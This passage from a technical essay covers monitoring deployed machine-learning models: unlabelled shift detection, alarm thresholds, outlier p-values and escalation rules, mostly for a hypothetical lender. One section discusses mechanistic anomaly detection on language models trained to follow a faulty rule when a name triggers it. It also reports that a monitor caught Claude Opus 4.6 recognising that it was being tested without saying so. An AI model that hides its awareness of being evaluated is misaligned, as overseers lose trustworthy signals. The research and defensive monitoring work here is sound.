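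Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing outcomes with estimates. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors, then use labelled data to find a cutoff for predicted error above which most cases have large errors. In live use, they count the cases above the cutoff. The second model can be quite inaccurate, since it only has to separate large errors from small ones. In tests on four tabular datasets, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but the method still detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On census data from different states and years, the method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false.

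The method's guarantee assumes that the share of cases wrongly marked as having large errors does not rise after deployment. Like importance monitoring, the method misses concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

That assumption is unnecessary if a few true outcomes are available. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to guess the outcomes, then corrects the resulting error rate with a small labelled sample. For example, suppose the guesses give an error rate of 8% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, they give 7%, but the true rate is 12%. Adding that 5-point difference to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 13%. The false alarm guarantee holds however bad the guesses are, but bad guesses slow detection.

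The combined method has produced modest gains so far. In an image test with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step, the error passed its limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only the labelled cases raised one at about step 800. A method using no labels did not raise an alarm. In a test on a language model that answers questions, the combined method reduced the delay from 250 steps to 220.

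Fraud teams can use this method by having analysts check a random sample of recent payments. Lenders can't, because loan outcomes take too long to arrive. An underwriter could review a sample of loans, but that would measure how often the model agrees with the underwriter, not how often borrowers default.

### One credit model under each method

A hypothetical lender has a model with 20 features and receives 500 applications a day. The average absolute attribution of income is 10 points, with a standard deviation of 6 points across applicants, and the reference contains 15,000 applications. From random sampling alone, the difference between the daily average and the reference average has a standard deviation of 6 × √(1/500 + 1/15,000), or 0.27 points. The example assumes that the other features are equally noisy and that all 20 vary independently.

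A fault now deletes some applicants' incomes, which reduces income's attribution to zero for those applicants. Losing 5% of incomes lowers the importance by 0.5 points, and losing 10% lowers it by 1 point. Google's default of 0.3 would be useless here, because at least one of the 20 features would exceed it by chance on almost every day. The other methods give these results:

| Method | Limit for income | False alarms | Average delay, 5% missing | Average delay, 10% missing |
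|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, set for one false alarm a year | 1.04 points | 1 a year | 42 days | 2 days |
| Shewhart chart, three sigma | 0.82 points | 19 a year | 8 days | 1 day |
| CUSUM, set for one false alarm a year | on the running sum | 1 a year | 6 days | 3 days |
| Anytime-valid test on ranks | on the wealth | 5% chance of ever having one | over a month, perhaps never | about a month |
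| Costs of 2,000 and 100,000 | 0.83 points | 9 a year | 9 days | 1 day |

The resampling row uses a normal distribution so that the numbers can be worked out by hand. Real resampling wouldn't need that assumption.

The anytime-valid row uses Farran's recursion with four bins after 100 quiet days. To cover 20 features, the lender can average the wealth of 20 separate tests, since the average of several fair games is also fair. A fault in income alone then triggers an alarm only when the income test's wealth reaches about 400, instead of 20.

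In the cost row, a harmful fault occurs on 1 day in 200 and lowers one feature's importance by 1 point, with every feature equally likely to be affected. Only a fall in importance raises an alarm. Each feature has a 1 in 4,000 chance of a fault on a given day, so an alarm requires evidence about 80 times as likely with a fault as without one. The resulting limit is, by coincidence, almost the same as the three-sigma limit. If each day of delay costs 5,000 instead, the limit rises to 1.05 points, close to the one from resampling.

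The best choice for this lender is probably a CUSUM for small persistent faults and the 1.04-point limit for sudden large ones. Together they would cause about two false alarms a year. If consecutive days are correlated, the CUSUM needs a higher limit, which the lender can find by running the CUSUM on past data.

### Tuning with injected faults

All of these delays depend on the assumed size of the fault. An owner can find out which sizes matter by damaging old data deliberately:

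1. Take labelled windows from a period with no known faults.
2. Damage one feature at a time. Delete 5%, 10% or 20% of its values, swap two category codes, change its units or freeze it at last week's values.
3. Recompute the scores, the attributions and the model's error.
4. Mark the fault as harmful if the error rises beyond what the owner accepts.
5. Choose the threshold that best separates harmful faults from harmless ones.

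Step 4 matters because a threshold tuned to catch every shift may mostly catch harmless ones. Amoukou and colleagues created shifts in one feature at a time. They removed most of the training cases above or below the feature's median, or all the cases in one category, then gradually brought them back after deployment. Of 7,273 such shifts, only about 17% detectably raised the model's average error, although 41% detectably raised the share of large errors.

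Some of the injected faults should produce results near the threshold. Narayanan and Nagaraj injected drift into seven agents, and their monitor flagged all seven, but every result was at least 3.3 times the threshold. Their test therefore shows that the monitor detects large changes, but it doesn't show where detection starts to fail. Injecting harmless changes, such as a different mix of regions, also helps, as does keeping some types of fault out of the tuning for a final test. Faults in the inputs can't simulate concept drift, so the tuning doesn't test how the monitor handles it.

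Suppose the lender finds that its losses barely change when 10% of income values are missing but increase substantially when 20% are missing. The 10% fault lowers the importance of income by 1 point, and the 20% fault lowers it by 2 points. With a threshold of 1.5 points, the monitor would catch the 20% fault on the first day 97% of the time. It would raise an alarm about the 10% fault on only 3% of days, and sampling noise alone would almost never trigger an alarm.

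## Flagging single decisions made for unusual reasons

A monitor can find individual loan applications or payments that someone should review before they go through by comparing each decision's attribution vector with the vectors of many earlier decisions. If the new vector is unlike the earlier ones, the model has reached its score in an unusual way, and the monitor can send the case to a person. A threshold on a daily average cannot identify these individual cases.

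A new model also needs a new reference for flagging single decisions, because models that make identical predictions can produce substantially different attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found this when comparing models on 24 datasets, especially between different types of model, such as trees and linear models.

### Scoring one vector

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector φ is from the average reference vector μ, allowing for how the attributions usually vary together:

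D = √( (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference vectors. Suppose the attributions of income and savings both average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.8. An applicant with attributions of +2 and +2 has a distance of 2.1. One with +2 and −2 has a distance of 6.3. Neither attribution would stand out on its own, but the model rarely counts income in someone's favour and savings against them.

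With many features, a single strange attribution can be hard to detect from D² alone. For 20 independent, normally distributed attributions, D² averages 20. If one of them is four standard deviations from its average, it contributes 16 and the other 19 contribute about 19, for a total of about 35. About 2% of ordinary cases score that high, although a given attribution is that extreme in only about 1 in 16,000.

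The distance also assumes that the reference vectors form a single cluster. A fraud model might have two ways of reaching a high score, one through the device and one through the location. Half of the reference payments have attributions near 4 for device and 0 for location, and the other half have the reverse. A payment with attributions of 2 and 2 resembles none of them, but its distance is zero because it is exactly at the average. If the attributions within each half have a standard deviation of 0.5, a payment at the centre of either half has a distance of about 1, so the monitor would rank the unusual payment as the most normal.

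SHAP vectors form separate clusters in at least some cases. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) trained three kinds of model on simulated data with three classes. The SHAP vectors for each kind of model formed four main clusters, because the rule that assigned the classes let a data point qualify for one class in two ways.

Nearest-neighbour methods avoid this problem. The simplest uses the distance to, say, the tenth-nearest reference vector, which is large for the payment with attributions of 2 and 2. Attributions are all in units of the score, so this distance needs no rescaling, and a feature that barely moves the score cannot trigger a flag. Such a feature can trigger one under the Mahalanobis distance, because if its attributions normally have a standard deviation of 0.001 points, a change of 0.01 points counts as ten standard deviations.

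An isolation forest, the method in Ozechi's fraud study, can also score attribution vectors. Each of its random splits uses one feature, so it isolates an extreme attribution in a few splits but needs more to isolate an unusual combination of ordinary ones. A nearest-neighbour score seems the best default for attributions, with a separate check for extreme values of single features.

### From score to p-value

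None of these scores has an obvious threshold. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how to convert any of them into a p-value:

1. Fit the scoring method on one part of the reference data.
2. Score the other part, which contains n cases that the method has not seen.
3. Score the new decision and compute

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as large) / (n + 1)

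If the new decision comes from the same distribution as the reference cases, it is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The chance that its p-value is 1% or lower is therefore at most 1%, even with a crude scoring method, though a crude method catches fewer of the unusual cases.

Suppose n is 500. If four reference scores are at least as large as the new one, p is 5/501, or 1.0%. If none is, p is 1/501, or about 0.2%, the lowest possible value. A monitor with a threshold of 0.1% would therefore never flag anything. It would need at least 999 reference cases.

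The continuous checking methods in the previous section accumulate p-values over many windows. In this section, each p-value is for a single case, and the main constraint is how many cases people can review.

### How many reviews to expect

At a threshold of 1%, a model that makes 10,000 decisions a day produces about 100 reviews a day, even if every decision is normal. A team that can do 40 reviews a day needs a threshold of 0.4%. With 500 reference cases, that threshold flags any decision that scores above the second-highest reference score. That score varies a lot from one reference sample to another. The last column of the table gives the range that covers nine out of ten random reference samples.

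| Threshold | Reference cases | Average reviews per day | Range across reference samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 100 | 39 to 182 |
| 0.4% | 500 | 40 | 7 to 95 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 100 | 84 to 117 |
| 0.4% | 9,999 | 40 | 30 to 51 |

The owner draws the reference sample only once, so with an unrepresentative sample, a team that planned for 40 reviews a day could get 95 every day until someone changes the threshold. Bates and colleagues warn about such "unlucky" samples and offer adjusted p-values that stay valid for a chosen share of users, such as 90%, but the adjustment makes the monitor less sensitive. Using more reference cases is easier where possible, and most owners should have plenty because attributions don't require outcomes.

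Even with a good reference sample, a team that can do 40 reviews a day shouldn't aim for an average of 40, because the backlog from busy days would build up. Flagging 0.3% of decisions gives an average of 30 a day, and only about 3% of days go over 40. The team could instead review the 40 highest-scoring cases each day, but it would have to wait until the day was over to pick them, which is too late for a card payment.

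Bates and colleagues suggest controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of normal cases among the flagged ones, because each flag may lead to a manual review and a call to the customer. The standard procedure sorts the day's m p-values, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most r × α/m, where α is the acceptable share, and flags the r cases with the smallest p-values. With 10,000 decisions and α = 10%, flagging 40 cases requires p-values of 0.04% or lower, which takes about 2,500 reference cases. With 500 reference cases, the procedure would flag nothing unless at least 200 decisions tied for the lowest possible p-value.

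They tested this on public credit-card data, using an isolation forest on the payment records themselves. The adjusted p-values kept the false discovery rate within its limit for at least 90% of simulated users, while the ordinary p-values did so only on average. But outliers made up 10% of each test set and only about 0.17% of the full dataset, so a real fraud team would have a much harder task.

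These guarantees all assume that live decisions come from the same distribution as the reference cases. A change in the mix of applicants will raise the number of flags even if the model treats everyone as before. A jump from 100 flags a day to 300 is therefore better treated as an alarm about the whole model than as 300 separate cases.

### Who gets flagged

The guarantee of at most 1% is an average over all applicants, so the monitor can still flag some groups much more often than others. Suppose 10,000 people apply each day and the monitor flags 1% of them, which leads to 100 reviews. If it flags 10% of a group of 500 applicants, that group would account for 50 of the reviews, and the other 9,500 applicants would account for the remaining 50. Members of the group would be 19 times as likely to face a review, even though the guarantee holds.

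Small groups are at risk of being flagged too often because they have few similar cases in the reference data. People with short credit histories, for example, may get attributions that are unusual overall but sensible for them. Even a moderate difference in a group's average score can raise its flag rate substantially, because flags come from the tail of the distribution. If scores are normally distributed and a threshold flags 1% of all cases, it will flag about 3.4% of a small group whose average is half a standard deviation higher, and about 9% if the average is a full standard deviation higher.

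Mougan Navarro's tests on US income data give some indirect evidence about the size of differences between groups. In these tests, a classifier only weakly detected a batch in which half the respondents were Asian. But the tests compared whole distributions and didn't count how many people in each group an outlier monitor would flag.

The local outlier factor, another nearest-neighbour score, should reduce the problem. It compares a case's distance to its neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own neighbours, so a member of a sparse but consistent group gets a normal value of about 1. This works only if the group has more reference cases than the number of neighbours the score uses.

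The owner can also compute p-values separately for each group, which limits every group's flag rate to 1%. But a group that makes up 5% of 500 reference cases has only 25 cases. Its lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/26, or 3.8%, so the monitor would never flag its members. A p-value of 1% requires 99 cases from the group, or about 2,000 reference cases in all. The owner also has to know who belongs to the group, and many lenders don't record ethnicity.

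A monitor may be right to flag some groups more often than others, because a model trained on few members of a group may make more mistakes about them. Review helps applicants when it corrects a mistake, but otherwise it only delays their loans. An owner should therefore record, for each group, the share of decisions flagged and the share of flagged decisions that turned out to be wrong. If the monitor flags a group more often but finds fewer errors per flag, the group's members are facing extra delays for no good reason.

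### Unusual attributions and wrong decisions

A model can make a wrong decision for its usual reasons, and an unusual applicant can get the right decision, so unusual attributions may not indicate errors. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from corrupted inputs. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, trained a detector on SHAP values from the internal layers of image classifiers, and it accurately separated normal images from ones altered to fool the classifier. That detector learned from examples of altered images, which a monitor for unforeseen faults wouldn't have. Results on tabular data are less encouraging. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) typically found an anomalous SHAP value in fewer than 7% of deliberately altered intensive-care records.

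*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) used attributions at a later stage, to identify which of a nuclear reactor's signals were falsified. A separate model predicted the readings, and SHAP divided that model's prediction error among the signals. The falsified signals made negative contributions, while the others contributed almost nothing. As with whole-model monitoring, attributions may be more useful for locating a fault than for detecting it.

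Monitoring attributions can miss extreme input errors in tree models. If a clerk types an income with two extra zeros, a tree model treats it like any other income above its highest income split, so the attribution of income may look like that of an ordinary high earner. The attribution vector would look odd only if the rest of the application didn't fit a high earner. A simple upper limit on the income field would catch the mistake.

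None of these studies tests whether a credit or triage model is wrong more often when its attributions are unusual. An owner can test this on labelled held-out cases. With 20,000 cases, for example, a 1% threshold flags about 200. If the model is wrong in 8% of all cases but 15% of the flagged ones (30 of 200), the difference is more than three standard errors and probably real. The owner should then compare flagged cases with unflagged ones that have similar scores, because decisions close to the cutoff are wrong more often whatever their attributions. If the difference disappears, sending borderline scores to review would work just as well without attributions.

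### Unusual reasons inside a language model

Some organisations use language models to make decisions, such as whether a written insurance claim meets the policy's conditions. A claim letter has no fixed columns like income or debts, so there is no standard list of input features to monitor. But each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes the text, and "feature" here can mean a pattern in the activations.

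Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in November 2022, proposes a way to use this internal activity. His example is a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. In the trusted examples, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. In a new case, the model again predicts that the cameras will show a diamond, but because a robber will replace it with a fake. The predicted images are the same, so checking the output can't distinguish the two cases. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead checks whether the explanation for the trusted predictions also covers the new one.

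Christiano distinguishes flagging unusual reasons from ordinary outlier detection, which looks for strange inputs. A model can process a strange input in the normal way, or an innocuous one in a strange way. He starts from the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output, and asks how much of it comes from the normal reasons. SHAP divides the same difference among the inputs instead of the steps inside the model. Christiano acknowledged that ARC didn't yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and that there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible.

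Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested simpler versions that need no such definition. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice" names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob" names. They gave the detectors only easy questions with Alice names as trusted data, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob cases among hard questions with names that were not in that data.

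The researchers mainly used vectors of activations and vectors of attributions. Each attribution estimated how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one internal component produced its average output. The researchers scored both kinds of vector with the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor. The local outlier factor had a higher average AUC for both models and both kinds of vector, by 0.02 to 0.09, as one would expect if normal cases form several clusters.

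The next table gives the AUC for telling Bob cases from Alice cases, averaged over detectors. "Not learned" means the model never learned the faulty rule, so it had no unusual behaviour to detect.

| Questions about | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 (not learned) | 0.89 |
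| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 (not learned) |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 (not learned) |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.42 (not learned) |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic but failed on sentiment for both models and on populations for Llama. The data may partly explain the populations failure. The correct answer was "yes" for all the easy questions with Alice names and "no" for all the hard ones, so even normal test cases differed from the trusted ones. But Mistral's detectors worked on the same data.

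Johnston and colleagues also report that detection was worse on Llama, the more capable model, and suggest this could be a general trend. The table gives little support for a trend. On the seven kinds of question where Llama learned the faulty rule, the averages are 0.80 for Llama and 0.84 for Mistral, and the whole gap comes from the questions about populations.

The result for modular addition on Mistral is more worrying. The model hardly changed its behaviour for Bob names, but the detectors still separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.88. They must have been responding to something in the names or context that had little effect on the answers. A claims department using such a detector could end up reviewing everyone who writes in an unusual style, which is another case of the small-group problem.

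Even a detector with a decent AUC leads to few useful reviews when unusual reasons are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 decisions a day are made for unusual reasons and the detector has an AUC of 0.85, about the best average on Mistral for a detector trained only on trusted data. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 1% of normal decisions catches about 4 of the 20 and flags about 100 normal ones. A threshold that flags 0.4% of normal decisions catches about 2 and flags about 40 normal ones. With an AUC of 0.99, the detector would catch about 17 at the 1% threshold, which would be well worth a team's time.

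Simply joining the two kinds of vector did not improve performance, even though the attributions sometimes worked modestly where the activations were no better than chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and more realistic tests. That seems fair, because a name in a prompt is a much simpler trigger than anything likely to cause problems in a claims department.

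*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) presents a newer method that tests whether any trusted example can explain the model's behaviour on the new case, instead of measuring distances between activations. It adapts influence functions, which estimate how strongly one example affects a model's behaviour on another, and treats the case as anomalous if its links to the trusted examples are weak. The method uses the model's own answer in place of the true one, so it could run during a lender's blind period.

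### Putting internal activity into words

A reviewer can see from a high distance score that something is unusual, but not what. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the AI company Anthropic that describes activations in readable text. One language model turns an activation into text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The researchers trained the pair to make the reconstruction as close as possible, so the text has to carry information about the activation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not said so.

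The descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation if the model has inferred it from the text, which is useful when checking decisions for discrimination. But a trait can be present in the activations without affecting the answer. A reviewer could test whether it did by changing the wording that reveals the applicant's gender and rerunning the case. The descriptions can also be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful explanations.

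In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that can help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write reveals less. Monitors that inspect a model's internal activity can catch some of what this misses, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

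Most organisations that use a commercial language model cannot run these monitors themselves, because the provider returns only text, not activations. They would need a model whose weights they can download. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and trained versions of the tool for several popular models of that kind.

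## When an alarm should go to a human, and what happens then

An alarm threshold determines when a monitor reports a change. The organisation also needs an escalation trigger, a rule for which alarms go to a person, which person, and how fast. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do most of the investigating. The automated responses they found were mainly retraining the model and blocking unacceptable output.

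### Building the trigger

A trigger can depend on how large the shift is, how long it lasts, whether a second signal supports it, and what is at stake in the affected decisions.

The size of a shift needs to be measured both in standard deviations, which measure the evidence for a change, and in points, which are a rough guide to how much the change matters. The lender from the threshold examples receives 500 applications a day and scores them with 20 features, and sampling noise gives each feature's daily importance a standard deviation of about 0.27 points. A shift of 1.1 points is about four standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be chance. If the lender had 50,000 applications a day, a shift of 0.3 points would be more than five standard deviations but would hardly affect anyone.

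The easiest way to guard against chance alarms is to require several in a row before escalating. If a test has a 5% false alarm rate and the windows are independent, the probability of three false alarms in a row is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. For one feature checked daily, that happens about once in 23 years. For 20 independent features, it happens about once in 14 months if the same feature must trigger all three alarms. If the alarms can come from different features, the rule is nearly useless, because at least one of the 20 triggers a false alarm on 64% of days.

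The drawback is that a fault large enough to raise an alarm every day now takes two extra days to reach anyone, and a smaller fault takes longer. The last column of the table is calculated for a fault that the test detects on 70% of days.

| Rule | Chance of a match with no change | Average days until a person hears |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1 in 20 | 1.4 |
| Three alarms in five windows | 1 in 860 | 4.5 |
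| Three alarms in a row | 1 in 8,000 | 6.4 |

Windows are rarely independent. Importance drifts with the season and the mix of applicants, so one high day tends to follow another. If the chance of an alarm is 50% on the day after an alarm, the probability of three in a row is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 80. Overlapping windows are even less independent because they share data. A seven-day window that moves forward daily has six days in common with the previous one, so a second alarm mostly repeats the first.

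The windows are also all compared with the same reference. If the reference is only as large as one window, its sampling error affects every comparison, and the chance of three alarms in a row rises to about 1 in 300 even when the daily data are independent. The lender should therefore count how often such a run would have occurred in past quiet data, instead of relying on the figure of 1 in 8,000. A CUSUM chart accounts for both the size of a change and how long it lasts, so a lender that uses one can do without a separate run rule.

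Requiring a second signal to agree is hard to get right because signals can be wrong together. *DriftGuard*, the supply-chain system, raises an alarm only when at least three of its four detectors agree. In tests with injected drift, it detected 98% of cases with a 3% false positive rate and a median delay of five days. If the four detectors were independent, each would need a false positive rate of about 21% for the combined rate to be 3%. More likely, they tend to be wrong together, since three of them use the same forecast errors.

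A lender could not copy this vote, because three of the four detectors need outcomes and repayment data take months to arrive. Until then, only the detector that checks the inputs would work, so the required three votes would be impossible. The lender could still monitor the share of missing values, the distribution of scores and the approval rate. These signals also share data with the attributions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

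It is better to use agreement between attributions and scores to speed up an alarm than to require it before raising one. When a model falls back on other features, its attributions can shift before its scores do, and a trigger that waited for the scores would miss that early warning.

The team running a model can often count how many decisions a fault could change. Suppose income is missing for 100 of the day's 500 applicants. The lender can score each of those 100 twice, once with the lowest plausible income and once with the highest. If both scores fall on the same side of the cutoff, the missing income doesn't affect that decision. If they fall on different sides for 15 applicants, up to 15 people a day may be getting the wrong decision, and the lender can identify them.

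### Triggers that need no statistics

Some events should go straight to a person whatever the test results are:

- An important feature has the same attribution in every case.
- A required sign reverses, so that higher debts lower somebody's predicted risk.
- A feature that the model must not use has an attribution other than zero.
- The attributions no longer add up to the score minus the baseline.
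- The monitor has received no data.

The first of these can be detected by checking whether the feature's attributions vary at all. It is usually described as the feature's importance falling to zero, which would miss some complete failures. Suppose a linear model adds 0.5 points for every thousand of income, and the average income is 40,000. If a broken pipeline replaces every income with the average, each applicant's attribution for income is zero. If it replaces every income with 0, each attribution is −20 points. With a normal importance of 10 points, income would then seem twice as important as before, although the model had lost all information about it.

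The lender can check the sign rule, one of the written expectations discussed earlier, without waiting for unusual applicants. Every day and after every update, it scores the same 100 test applications, raises their debts by 10% and scores them again. This test has no sampling noise, so a single reversal means that somebody has changed the model or the code that prepares its inputs.

The last two events point to a fault in the monitor. They still need a prompt response, because a broken monitor may raise no alarms, which looks the same as a healthy model. Hard triggers produce false alarms when a team retires a feature without telling the people who run the monitor, so planned changes need a shared log.

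### Three tiers for a lender

The lender's thresholds from the earlier examples fit into three tiers. The top tier uses the 1.5-point limit that the lender set by deliberately corrupting old data.

| Tier | Condition | Recipient | Deadline | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log | One feature moves by 0.55 to 1.04 points for a day | The monitoring record, which the model team reads monthly | None | Keep the data, adjust thresholds at the monthly review |
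| 2. Analyst | One feature moves by more than 1.04 points in a day, or the CUSUM raises an alarm | The analyst on duty | One working day | Diagnose the cause, send affected applications to manual review, pass the alarm to tier 3 |
| 3. Owner | A hard trigger, or a move of more than 1.5 points with a second signal, or an analyst's finding that wrong decisions are going out | A named manager accountable for the lending decisions, or a deputy | Two hours, and before the next refusal letters go out | Manual review, previous model, suspension |

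Sampling noise alone would put about 330 entries a year into the first tier, so nobody should get a message about them. The second tier would get about two false alarms a year from noise, plus an unknown number from harmless changes in the mix of applicants. The deadlines are judgments, and other lenders could reasonably choose different ones. If the model makes decisions at weekends, though, an analyst has to be on duty then too.

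Naveed and colleagues suggest recalibrating thresholds using the log of alarms that people confirmed and dismissed, together with a sample of cases that raised no alarm. Without that sample, the lender would not learn about the faults its monitoring missed.

Each of the owner's three actions can fail in its own way:

**Manual review** is the least disruptive action, but it doesn't scale. Reviewing 500 applications a day at 20 minutes each would take more than 20 full-time underwriters. Reviewing only the 15 whose decisions depend on the missing income would take five hours.

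**Reverting to the previous model** helps if the new model introduced the fault. If the fault is in the data pipeline, the previous model probably uses the same broken feature. A lender can prepare for this by keeping a simpler model that doesn't use the features most likely to fail, along with reference attributions for it.

**Suspension** stops the harm from new decisions but makes every applicant wait. It is far more disruptive than checking the data and therefore needs stronger evidence, so the analyst cannot order it alone.

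The list leaves out retraining because the lender's latest labelled loans are a year old and come from a time when the income data were complete. A model retrained on them would rely on income just as much as before, unless someone removed the feature first. Google's engineer, by contrast, could restore accuracy by retraining after F1 lost coverage because recommendation models get fresh outcomes within minutes.

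None of these actions corrects the decisions already made, so the owner should also have the authority to reopen applications refused since the fault began. This requires storing the inputs and attributions for every decision, not just a sample. A second person should approve the restart, because the team that wants the model back is not a good judge of whether it is ready.

### Finding the cause

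The analyst first checks whether the monitor's own settings or software changed. It then helps to compare the attribution alarm with a check on the same feature's inputs, as Taly and Sato advise. The examples in earlier sections suggest what each combination of results usually means.

| | Attributions shifted | Attributions stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Input shifted** | A feature the model uses has changed. Look for missing values, new units or a new mix of applicants. | The model ignores the feature or is insensitive to the change. Ask whether the outcome might now depend on it. |
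| **Input stable** | A feature that interacts with this one has changed, or someone has updated the model. | Nothing visible has changed. Concept drift remains possible, and only outcomes can show it. |

The top left cell describes the most common reason to call another team. Finding the right team is often the hard part. Among the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, the most common problem, found in 31, was locating a fault across a system's components. They divided a production system into five layers, from data preparation to the business process that uses the output, and none of the sources monitored all five. An attribution monitor covers the model's layer, but the fault may have started in a pipeline that someone else runs.

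If the mix of applicants has changed, the analyst will want to know which groups grew or shrank. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) traces a shift in a model's average prediction to changes in the size of subgroups. The method again uses the Shapley formula, but the "players" are proportions, such as the share of applicants who have a job and the share of employed applicants who earn a high income.

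Suppose a small decision tree gives an approval score of 0.9 to employed applicants with high incomes, 0.6 to other employed applicants and 0.2 to everyone else. The share of applicants who are employed then falls from 80% to 60%, while the share of employed applicants who have high incomes rises from 50% to 70%.

| Proportions used | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both old | 0.640 |
| New employment, old incomes | 0.530 |
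| Old employment, new incomes | 0.688 |
| Both new | 0.566 |

Changing employment first lowers the average score by 0.110, and changing it second lowers the average score by 0.122, so employment contributes the mean of the two, −0.116. Incomes contribute +0.042, the mean of +0.048 and +0.036. Together, these contributions account for the whole drop of 0.074. An analyst who looked only at the average score would see a modest decline and miss that higher incomes among those still in work had partly offset a large fall in employment.

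Most deployed tree models combine hundreds of trees, so the proportions in any one tree don't determine the score. Bewley and colleagues analyse each tree separately and keep the one that leaves the least of the shift unexplained. In a forest of 100 trees that predicted whether breast tumours were malignant, the best tree left 0.4% of the shift unexplained and the worst left 31.2%. The calculation took about a second. For other kinds of model, the researchers train a single tree to approximate the original.

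This is quick enough to run on every alarm, but another tree might explain the shift almost as well with different subgroups. The method also explains only changes in the average prediction, so it can't explain score changes that leave the average the same. It doesn't show whether the new predictions are worse.

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) aim to answer that last question with a method called XPE, described in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*. They first pair each live case with its most plausible counterpart in the reference data by minimizing the total distance across all pairs. They then switch features from the reference value to the live value in different combinations, estimate how the model's error changes, and divide that change among the features with the Shapley formula.

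XPE addresses a weakness in the usual shortcut of looking for an important feature that has drifted. As Decker and colleagues point out, a model can be robust to the drift that occurred, in which case that feature did not harm performance. They also acknowledge that no method can estimate error under every possible shift without outcomes, so the analyst has to assume that the shift is of a suitable kind. Concept drift would make the estimate wrong without warning. It seems reasonable to use XPE to decide what to investigate first, but not to close an alarm.

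### How people respond

Little direct evidence exists on what happens after a model monitor sends an alert. A review by Naveed and colleagues found 15 sources that describe badly chosen thresholds and the resulting alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to alarms. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, nine evaluated theirs in live production, and only two ran a user study. The review does not report the share of alarms that people act on. Measurements of how people respond to alarms come from older work in other fields.

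*Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, these participants responded to about a quarter of all alarms.

That habit changes which monitor is better. In the earlier base-rate example, only 8% of the sensitive setting's alarms were real, so staff who responded to 8% of alarms would act on fewer than one of the nine harmful windows it detected. With the strict setting, 41% of alarms were real, so staff would act on about three of the seven it detected. The strict setting misses more faults but would lead to four times as many repairs. The effect should be weaker in practice because analysts can look at an alarm before dismissing it, but it still supports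 using a strict second tier.

The volume of alarms matters as well as their reliability. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that primary-care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit, and less likely still when more of the reminders were repeats. People are therefore likely to start ignoring a monitor that sends a message for each of 12 correlated features every day until someone fixes the fault. It is better to send one message per incident that lists the features.

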